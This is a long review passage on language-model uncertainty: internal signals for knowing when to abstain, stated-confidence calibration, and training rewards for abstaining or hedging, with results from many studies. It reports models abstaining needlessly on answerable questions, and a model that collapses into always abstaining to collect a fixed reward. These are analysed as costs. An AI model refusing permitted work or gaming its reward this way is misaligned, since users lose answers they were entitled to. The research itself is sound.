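The two error rates add up to 61–63 points in every row. Amplifying the abstaining components therefore prevented about as many unsupported answers as it added needless abstentions, much as raising the answering threshold would. The experiment recorded only whether a model answered, so the number of correct answers lost is unknown.

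Removing the abstaining components made the models answer more often, as expected. Surprisingly, removing the answering components did too, and it also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The answering components apparently contribute more when a question is answerable, so they carry much of the information about which questions to answer. The paper's term for them, "commitment-promoting", describes only part of their role.

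The circuit was more useful as a source of information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of its components and used it to decide when to abstain. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit scored 69.4%, so the improvement came from information in the circuit that the models' own decisions had not fully used.

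### Hedges, abstentions and scores in controlled stories

A model can fail to express doubt in one format but express it in another. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) tests this with short stories that contain all the relevant evidence. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so it may or may not be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the pencil must be in the blue one.

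In different tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B completed a sentence about where the object was, answered with "I don't know" as an option, or gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, where anything below 5 counted as uncertain. The researchers then found 20 features that push the model towards words such as "might", and tripled the strength of those features in the stories where the model had been wrongly certain.

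| Form of reply | Wrongly certain in uncertain stories | Errors corrected by the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Abstention | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The same features affected both "might" and "I don't know", so hedging and abstaining share some internal mechanisms in this model. Suppressing these features reduced the model's accuracy at hedging in uncertain stories from 99% to 0%. The researchers found no equivalent group of features for certainty. Suppressing the features most specific to certainty left the model as certain as before, so they describe certainty as the model's default and uncertainty as an override.

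The Qwen result looks like the reverse of the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which abstains by default. But the two models were trained differently, and Haiku was tested on questions about named people, while Qwen was tested on puzzles that don't name anyone. Neither default necessarily holds for language models in general.

The prompt may partly explain the high error rate for confidence scores. The model had to rate its confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question" without answering first, and it could reasonably be certain that the story leaves the matter open. The researchers boosted the uncertainty features only where the model had made an error, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct firm answers the boost would turn into hedges.

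### Where a stated number comes from

In March 2026 Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two directions in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. To measure how far two directions u and v agree, they used the cosine of the angle between them:

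$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Steering along a confidence direction changed the confidence that the models stated. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with a strong downward push and 86% with an equal upward push. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is a "readout failure", meaning that the model has the information but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

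The cosine alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions and found them about as far apart as random sets. But when they defined each direction by the difference between average activations instead of by a probe's weights, the cosine rose to 0.26. That suggests a weak link between the two signals, at least when the model only rates its confidence.

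When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to the model's reasoning, but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating first. The request for a solution may be enough to cause the change.

They also used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each mathematics problem and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe was trained on the model's record of right and wrong answers, which the model has no access to. The result therefore shows that an outside tool can extract a good estimate from the activations, but not that the model already had an estimate it could report.

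Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a closer link between stated confidence and a model's assessment of its answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than Miao and Ungar's models. When they copied activations from just after a low-confidence answer into the same place after a high-confidence one, the model stated less confidence, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Those activations come before the point where the model states its confidence, so the model seems to assess an answer as it finishes reading it and retrieve the result later. The stored assessment also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone. The assessment is far from perfect, since Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

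When a model assesses its own answer, it can be biased in favour of whatever it has said. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced wrong answers with the right ones, as if the model had given them, and selected cases in which this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They found that a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the difference. Cutting fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones.

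A control experiment tested whether the circuit's effect depends on the answer being correct. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. Across many such questions, replacing the original answer with the right one reduced the preference for high numbers by 8.5 points. A plausible wrong answer such as "priest" reduced it by 7.7, and an irrelevant one such as "board game" by 8.7. The circuit therefore raises confidence in the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. This finding does not extend to the whole model. The researchers had set aside cases in which the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components in those cases were entirely different.

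Weakening the circuit made the models' stated confidence much better calibrated. On real search questions, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.103 and its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159. But the model got only 20.8% of these questions right, so stating 20.8% every time would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.165. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard statistical correction of the stated confidence, fitted to half of the labelled answers, gave an ECE of 0.016 on the other half.

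### Does a model express doubt without post-training?

Most of these models had been through post-training. To find out what happens without it, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early 20th century (*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*). Histories written in the language are full of real people and dated events, so the researchers could invent convincing false ones.

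They measured how unexpected each text was to the model by its perplexity. For a text x of T tokens, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = p(x)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 30 means the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Across 92 prompts of each kind, perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real events with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flight after passing his examination. The full prompts for real events appeared at most once in the training text, so memorised wording can't explain the difference.

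The model's expressions of doubt didn't follow this signal. It expressed doubt in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers measured it at seven points in a single training run. Officials in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model copied the habit. Seven other models without post-training, in English and Japanese, also didn't express significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. For example, the largest, GPT-2 XL (1.56 billion parameters), gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion.

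Chen and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained to say when it doesn't know. They provide evidence for this in small models, but overstate what the internal signal shows. High perplexity means that the model assigns a prompt low probability, not that it recognises it can't answer the question. A prompt describing a true but surprising event would also have high perplexity.

Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves similarly at a larger scale. When the Anthropic researchers removed the conversation format and had the model continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Ferrando and colleagues found their name features using a base model, and the same features changed how often the post-trained version abstained. These results suggest that pretraining produces signals of familiarity, and post-training connects them to saying "I don't know".

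### Missing information or a failure to report it?

A model could be overconfident because it has no information that its answer is doubtful, or because it has that information and doesn't express it. It needs more knowledge or a search tool in the first case, and different training or an intervention in the second.

The stories about boxes are the clearest case of a failure to report. Qwen3-4B had everything it needed in the story and usually hedged correctly when it could reply in words, but it gave the top score for most of the same stories. The commit-abstain circuit supports the same explanation for unanswerable questions, because a classifier found information there that the models' decisions did not reflect. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that teaching a model to state calibrated confidence mainly changed the late step that turns its activations into a stated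 number, as one would expect if the activations already held much of the information.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary factual errors. In the Karpathy example, researchers found a signal that the model recognised the name, but none that it was wrong about the paper. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. A model's internal states would then look much the same when it recalls a common misconception as when it recalls a fact.

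Even the best readings of activations miss a lot. Miao and Ungar's probe explained at most 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the classifier trained on the commit-abstain circuit still made the wrong decision on almost a fifth of questions. More complex tools may find more, but a developer can't assume that the remaining information exists. Some errors probably happen because the model fails to report information it has, and others because it lacks the information. Failure to report seems to matter most when the prompt itself shows that an answer isn't justified, and missing information when the model has confidently learned something false.

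### Do these findings apply to frontier models?

The known-name pathway has the strongest evidence of applying widely. Two research groups used different methods and found related mechanisms in open models from Google and Meta and in a commercial model from Anthropic. The commit-abstain circuit appeared in all ten of the original models, and the classifier also improved decisions in two larger ones, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. On new sets of questions, the classifier raised the accuracy of these two models by an average of 6.3 percentage points. These results suggest that the basic pattern isn't limited to very small models, although the leading models probably have far more than 35 billion parameters.

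The findings about stated confidence are less certain to apply to other models. Miao and Ungar tested nothing above 8 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues nothing above 7 billion, and Mazzaccara and colleagues only one model. The problem may be less severe in larger models, since Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 on trivia questions, compared with roughly 0.5 for the 3-billion-parameter models on other factual questions.

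Reasoning is a bigger obstacle than size to applying these results to leading models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Most of these experiments had the model reply at once. The commit-abstain margin, for example, depends on the first token of the reply. In a reasoning model, that token usually starts the reasoning, and the model's decision may change several times before it answers or abstains. Kumaran and colleagues did include one reasoning model, Magistral Small, and found evidence that it also stores an assessment of its answer before stating its confidence.

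## How are models trained to abstain or hedge, and what does it cost?

Developers can train a model to abstain or hedge when its activations already reflect uncertainty. They can show it examples of abstention, reward it for abstaining when it would have been wrong, or reward it for stating its confidence accurately. Most of these methods reduce errors, but some lose many more right answers than others. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on the same model and questions. Per 100 questions, fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" avoided 5 errors but lost 14 right answers, while reinforcement learning avoided 28 errors and lost about one right answer.

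The experiments below use open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the leading models.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model questions with right answers, including answers it doesn't know. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that this teaches a model to guess. They first have the model answer every training question once. They then pair each question with its right answer, adding "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to answer and then say whether it is sure. In a variant, "I don't know" replaces the answer, and later researchers have mostly compared their own methods with this variant.

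Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are correct. On facts from subject areas absent from the training data, LLaMA 13B scored 77.3 after R-Tuning and 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA 7B scored slightly lower after R-Tuning (74.6) than after ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

In a related procedure, described in its 2024 Llama 3 paper, Meta questioned the model about passages from its training text and taught it to decline questions that it consistently got wrong. A single wrong answer may be due to chance, so repeated wrong answers are better evidence that the model hasn't retained a fact.

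Both procedures can teach over-abstention. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, R-Tuning's single attempt has a 40% chance of marking it as one the model doesn't know. Meta's procedure reduces this problem by requiring consistent errors. But both procedures' labels describe the model before training, so they go out of date as it learns. Fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate its examples, with no separate penalty for needless abstention. If most of the examples say "I don't know", the model can imitate them fairly well by saying it to almost everything.

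Wei and colleagues found an extreme case. They used the "I don't know" variant and marked a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The outcome also depends on the model. When Pan and colleagues compared five training methods on AbstentionBench, R-Tuning had the lowest F1 score in five of six categories for Llama 3.1 8B, but the highest or joint highest in three for Qwen3-8B.

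### How the reward sets a threshold

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of replies to each question and software scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. A three-valued reward separates abstentions from errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a. A model with probability p of being right can expect 2p − 1 from answering, so abstaining is better when

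$$p < \frac{1+a}{2}$$

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tested how two small models respond to different values of a. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a dataset of medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

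| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained. That is the best policy, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

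With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question. It had been getting slightly less than half of them right, so answering them all would average a little below zero, while always abstaining averages 0.3. A model can get this higher reward without learning to distinguish between questions. Once it always abstains, every reply in a group gets the same score, so there is no above-average reply for training to reinforce.

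A model can also get stuck never abstaining. On competition mathematics, where the model has to write its own answer, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training. There were almost no abstentions to reward, so after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

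Jha and colleagues point out that errors fell by half compared with the original model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. But reinforcement learning without the extra stage had reached 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that model, the one taught to abstain gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems, but also 31 fewer right ones. Random labels can teach a model to produce the phrase, but they contain no information about when to use it.

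Qwen3 4B didn't collapse, but with a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer right answers per 100 questions than before training, along with 17 fewer wrong ones. With a reward of 0, it gave about 10 fewer right answers and made almost as many errors as before. The tests had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

### TruthRL and TIAR

Wei and colleagues got much better results with an abstention reward of 0. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents. With documents, Llama's share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

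Some of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning in general. When abstentions scored the same as errors, the model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Giving abstentions a separate score therefore avoided 20 errors per 100 questions but lost about 4 right answers. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrong.

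They also tried other rewards for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Right minus three times wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best. Of the three rewards, it gives the highest score on their measure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If each error instead cancels three right answers, as in the last column, the reward of 0.5 does better, as the formula predicts.

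TIAR, a method that Pan and colleagues proposed in May 2026, adjusts the effect of each abstention to the difficulty of the question. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. If a model writes eight replies to a question, and two are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention, the average reward is −0.375. The abstention is above average, so it becomes more likely. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.375 and the abstention becomes less likely.

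TIAR strengthens both effects. Let p̂ be the share of right answers among the replies that attempt one, and let  be how far a reply's reward is above the group's average, in standard deviations. For abstentions, TIAR uses

$$\hat{A}' = \hat{A} + \lambda(1 - 2\hat{p})$$

with λ usually set to 1. In the example with two right and five wrong, p̂ is 2/7, so the formula adds 0.43 to an  of about 0.44 and roughly doubles the push towards abstaining. It adds nothing when p̂ is one half, so the threshold stays at 50%. The method depends on how many sampled answers are right, not on how far they agree.

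Pan and colleagues make this adjustment after comparing each reward with the group's average. When they changed the reward itself instead, the average rose on hard questions, so training reinforced the few right answers less. With that change, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL.

TIAR's gains are small. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and subsets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% and 72.7%). The claim that it has the best F1 in five of six categories includes ties and categories where it was best with only one of two models. Each result comes from a single training run. The paper doesn't report error rates or results for the models before training, so it is unclear how many errors TIAR avoids.

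### Varying the penalty for errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition-style problems. They kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for a wrong answer, training a separate model for each penalty. They call this method reinforced hesitation.

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 avoided 5.2 errors per 100 problems and lost 0.9 right answers. About 1.4 of the avoided errors were badly formatted replies, which count as wrong. Higher penalties lost many more right answers for each error avoided. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 avoided another 2.5 errors and lost another 19 right answers, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one error matters more than keeping about 7.6 right answers.

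To measure over-abstention, the researchers checked how often the model trained without a penalty was right on the problems where each model usually abstained. The no-penalty model got 88% of all problems right, but only 34% of those where the penalty-1 model abstained, so the penalty-1 model had mostly chosen well when to abstain. The no-penalty model got 75% right where the penalty-10 model abstained, so most of the penalty-10 model's abstentions replaced answers that would probably have been right.

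Abstaining lost more right answers on medical questions. With no penalty for wrong answers, the smaller Qwen3 1.7B got about half of the MedMCQA questions right. With a penalty of 1, it made 28 fewer errors per 100 questions but also gave 18 fewer right answers. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on nearly everything. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 91% likely to be right, which may have been true of few questions.

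In another experiment, always abstaining was a mistake. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle and scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 per puzzle under the same scoring. Early in training, that model had abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but the rate later fell to about 10%. A developer who sees a model abstain on almost everything may therefore need to train it for longer before deciding that the penalty is too high.

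### Explaining what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One example asks for x² + y without defining y, so the model should abstain and say that y is missing.

In one study, researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judges its explanation correct. On an answerable problem, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

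This reward makes guessing better than abstaining on any answerable question, even if the model can only guess at random. A model that can't solve a problem should therefore abstain only if the problem is more than about 50% likely to be unanswerable, assuming it can explain why. The training teaches a model to detect faulty questions but gives it no incentive to abstain when it lacks an ordinary fact.

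On a test drawn mostly from AbstentionBench, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. The model both abstained and correctly explained the problem on 55.1% of the unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2% and needless abstentions from 18.8% to 20.4%.

The method preserves performance on answerable questions compared with the original model, as Liang and colleagues conclude, but the same training without unanswerable questions gave 67.5% accuracy and almost no needless abstentions. Including unanswerable questions therefore lost about 10 right answers per 100 answerable questions and avoided about 10 errors. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions and its accuracy fell to 46.1%, below that of the original model.

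### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by adding a Brier-score term to the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

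$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The model then earns 1 − (1−q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability. If p is 0.6, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't gain by choosing a bad answer and giving it low confidence.

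Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed.

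| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA and was far better calibrated, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less. Its Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), while a model with the same accuracy that gave 62.1% confidence for every answer would score about 0.235. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lowering the model's confidence overall.

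Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with reinforced hesitation on MATH. They let the RLCR model answer only when its stated confidence reached the threshold for each wrong-answer penalty. With a penalty of 1, the two methods performed similarly. With a penalty of 10, both models got just under 3% of the problems wrong, but the RLCR model got 42.7% right and the reinforced hesitation model trained for that penalty got 62.9% right. The RLCR model's stated confidence was apparently too imprecise near the top of the scale, where small differences determine whether it answers. However, reinforced hesitation requires training a new model for every penalty, while one RLCR model can be used for all of them.

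### Learning confidence from repeated answers

Measuring a model's confidence from ten sampled answers takes about ten times as long as asking the model to state its confidence as a number. In April 2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reported an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, the confidence that sampling would give. The researcher had registered the plan and its success criteria in advance, and the attempt did not meet those criteria.

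The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The researcher set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The targets therefore depended on an answer key as well as on the model's consistency. To avoid training the model on false statements, the researcher planned to use only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right.

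That filter ruined the experiment because most of the questions it left were ones the model had answered correctly every time. Nearly all the training examples therefore stated 95% confidence, and the model learned to state 95% confidence for almost every answer. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The researcher then removed the filter, which was not part of the registered plan, and trained on all 2,000 questions. This time the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control with the same confidence targets in random order scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the questions. But the model's stated probabilities were inaccurate. Almost all were 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time.

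Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. Training on the model's own wrong answers can't be the main reason, because accuracy fell as much when those answers were filtered out. It would take a larger test to tell whether the loss comes from the confidence targets or from fine-tuning a small model on short answers.

### What training cost

The table compares percentages of right answers, wrong answers and questions answered. The second column shows what the trained model is being compared with.

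| Method and test | Compared with | Right | Wrong | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning variant, Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG without documents | Before training | 40.1 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 39.5 | 84.6 → 65.3 |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG without documents | Before training | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 84.6 → 55.0 |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | Before training | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 92.3 → 76.0 |
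| Same | Same training, abstentions scored as errors | 60.3 → 56.6 | 39.5 → 19.4 | 99.8 → 76.0 |
| Abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | Before training | 65.4 → 48.0 | 27.3 → 10.3 | 92.7 → 59.0 |
| Reinforced hesitation, penalty 1, Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | Same training, no penalty | 88.5 → 87.6 | 11.4 → 6.3 | 99.9 → 93.9 |
| Reinforced hesitation, penalty 10, Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | Same training, no penalty | 88.5 → 62.9 | 11.4 → 2.8 | 99.9 → 65.6 |
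| Reinforced hesitation, penalty 1, Qwen3 1.7B, MedMCQA | Same training, no penalty | 50.1 → 31.9 | 49.9 → 21.9 | 100.0 → 53.8 |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen2.5 3B, answerable questions | Before training | 48.8 → 57.2 | 32.4 → 22.4 | 81.2 → 79.6 |
| Same | Same training, no unanswerable questions | 67.5 → 57.2 | 32.0 → 22.4 | 99.5 → 79.6 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0 → 62.1 | 37.0 → 37.9 | 100 → 100 |
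| Distillation without the filter, Gemma 3 4B, trivia | Before training | 57.2 → 49.7 | 42.8 → 50.3 | 100 → 100 |

Whether training a model to abstain appears to reduce its right answers can depend on the comparison. TruthRL with documents and Abstain-R1 both produced more right answers than the original model, but fewer than similar training that didn't teach abstention. The second comparison is a better measure of the loss, because reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate by itself, and that gain can hide the right answers lost to abstention.

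By that measure, accuracy held up best when the penalty was modest and the model could identify its doubtful answers. TruthRL with documents avoided about five errors for each right answer it lost, and reinforced hesitation with a penalty of 1 avoided about six on MATH. With the same penalty, reinforced hesitation avoided only about 1.5 on the medical questions. The version without a penalty correctly answered 38% of the medical questions on which the penalized model abstained, so those abstentions were a poor guide to which answers would have been wrong.

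On MATH, the penalty-10 model lost about three right answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile if one error does as much harm as ten right answers do good. On CRAG without documents, R-Tuning lost nearly the same number of right answers per error avoided, while TruthRL avoided far more errors and lost far fewer right answers.

Models trained with RLCR kept their coverage because RLCR never rewards withholding an answer. Coverage falls later if someone uses the stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

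### Results on new kinds of question

TruthRL transferred well to other factual questions. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but Llama's errors on real search queries without documents fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, with little change in accuracy. On school mathematics, errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly. TruthRL did less well where the model knew little. On questions requiring several steps of reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B's errors fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

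Reinforced hesitation transferred from the short medical questions in MedMCQA to MedQA, whose questions describe patients at length. With a penalty of 1, the model avoided about 1.5 errors for each right answer it lost, as it had on MedMCQA. Both datasets are medical and multiple-choice, so this is a fairly narrow test.

On six other datasets, the RLCR model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as on HotpotQA, but they matched its actual accuracy less closely, with calibration error rising from 0.03 to 0.21. A developer who needs accurate probabilities would have to check them again for each new kind of question. Damani and colleagues also trained a version on mathematics, starting with a short stage of fine-tuning on examples. This version was the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy on them fell sharply.

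Learning to abstain on unfamiliar facts doesn't seem to teach a model to notice every kind of faulty question. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 46.7% of questions with false premises after training on CRAG with either TruthRL or TIAR. Abstain-R1 does train on faulty questions, but it raised abstention on unanswerable questions by only 10 points on an outside test, compared with 59 points on the researchers' own test.

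### What companies have disclosed

Meta has described how it chose questions for Llama 3 to decline. Most of the TruthRL researchers also worked at Meta, and they released their code, but that doesn't show that Meta uses the method in its products. DeepSeek has published the basic reward for R1, which Mohamadi and colleagues describe as 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution don't give the rewards used in training. Mohamadi and colleagues say the reward functions used to train OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with reinforcement learning "are not documented". Outsiders therefore can't tell what penalty for errors, if any, led a model to abstain as readily as it does.

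Benchmarks can show how often a finished model is right, is wrong or abstains, but not how many right answers it lost by being trained to abstain. To show that, a company would have to publish results for the same model trained with and without a reward for abstaining, as Wei and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 8B.

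## Can the answering threshold be set when the model is used?

The penalty for errors used in training sets how readily a model abstains, but people use the same model for tasks in which errors do very different amounts of harm. The right answering threshold might be 50% for a trivia game and 90% for a question about a drug dose. A model with its threshold fixed at 50% would give doses that have almost an even chance of being wrong, and one fixed at 90% would withhold trivia answers that are 80% likely to be right.

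Suppose a model states 70% confidence in an answer and the penalty for an error is 4 points. The threshold is 4/(1+4), or 80%, so the model should abstain. Answering would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 points, while abstaining scores 0. With a penalty of 1 point, the same answer would average +0.4 points, and the model should give it.

A developer or user can try to set the threshold by stating it in the prompt, by having separate software withhold answers whose confidence score is below a cut-off, or by adjusting the process inside the model that produces the answer. OpenAI lets developers and users override its default on expressing doubt, but that helps only if the model can follow their instructions.

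### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions with a framework called RiskEval. Their prompt told the model it would get 1 point for a right answer, 0 for replying "ABSTAIN" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100. The prompt also asked for a numerical confidence level. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics.

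Raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changed how often the models abstained or how much confidence they stated. Confidence should stay stable, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but abstention should have risen steeply. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost every question.

To measure the loss, Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the best one given the model's own stated confidence c. When a model makes the other choice, its expected loss at penalty k is

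$$(1+k)\,\left|\,c - \frac{k}{1+k}\,\right|$$

In the example above, answering would lose 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points. Dividing this loss by 1+k gives 0.1, the distance between the confidence and the threshold, and makes results for different penalties comparable. The table gives results scaled this way for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Loss according to its own confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
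|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
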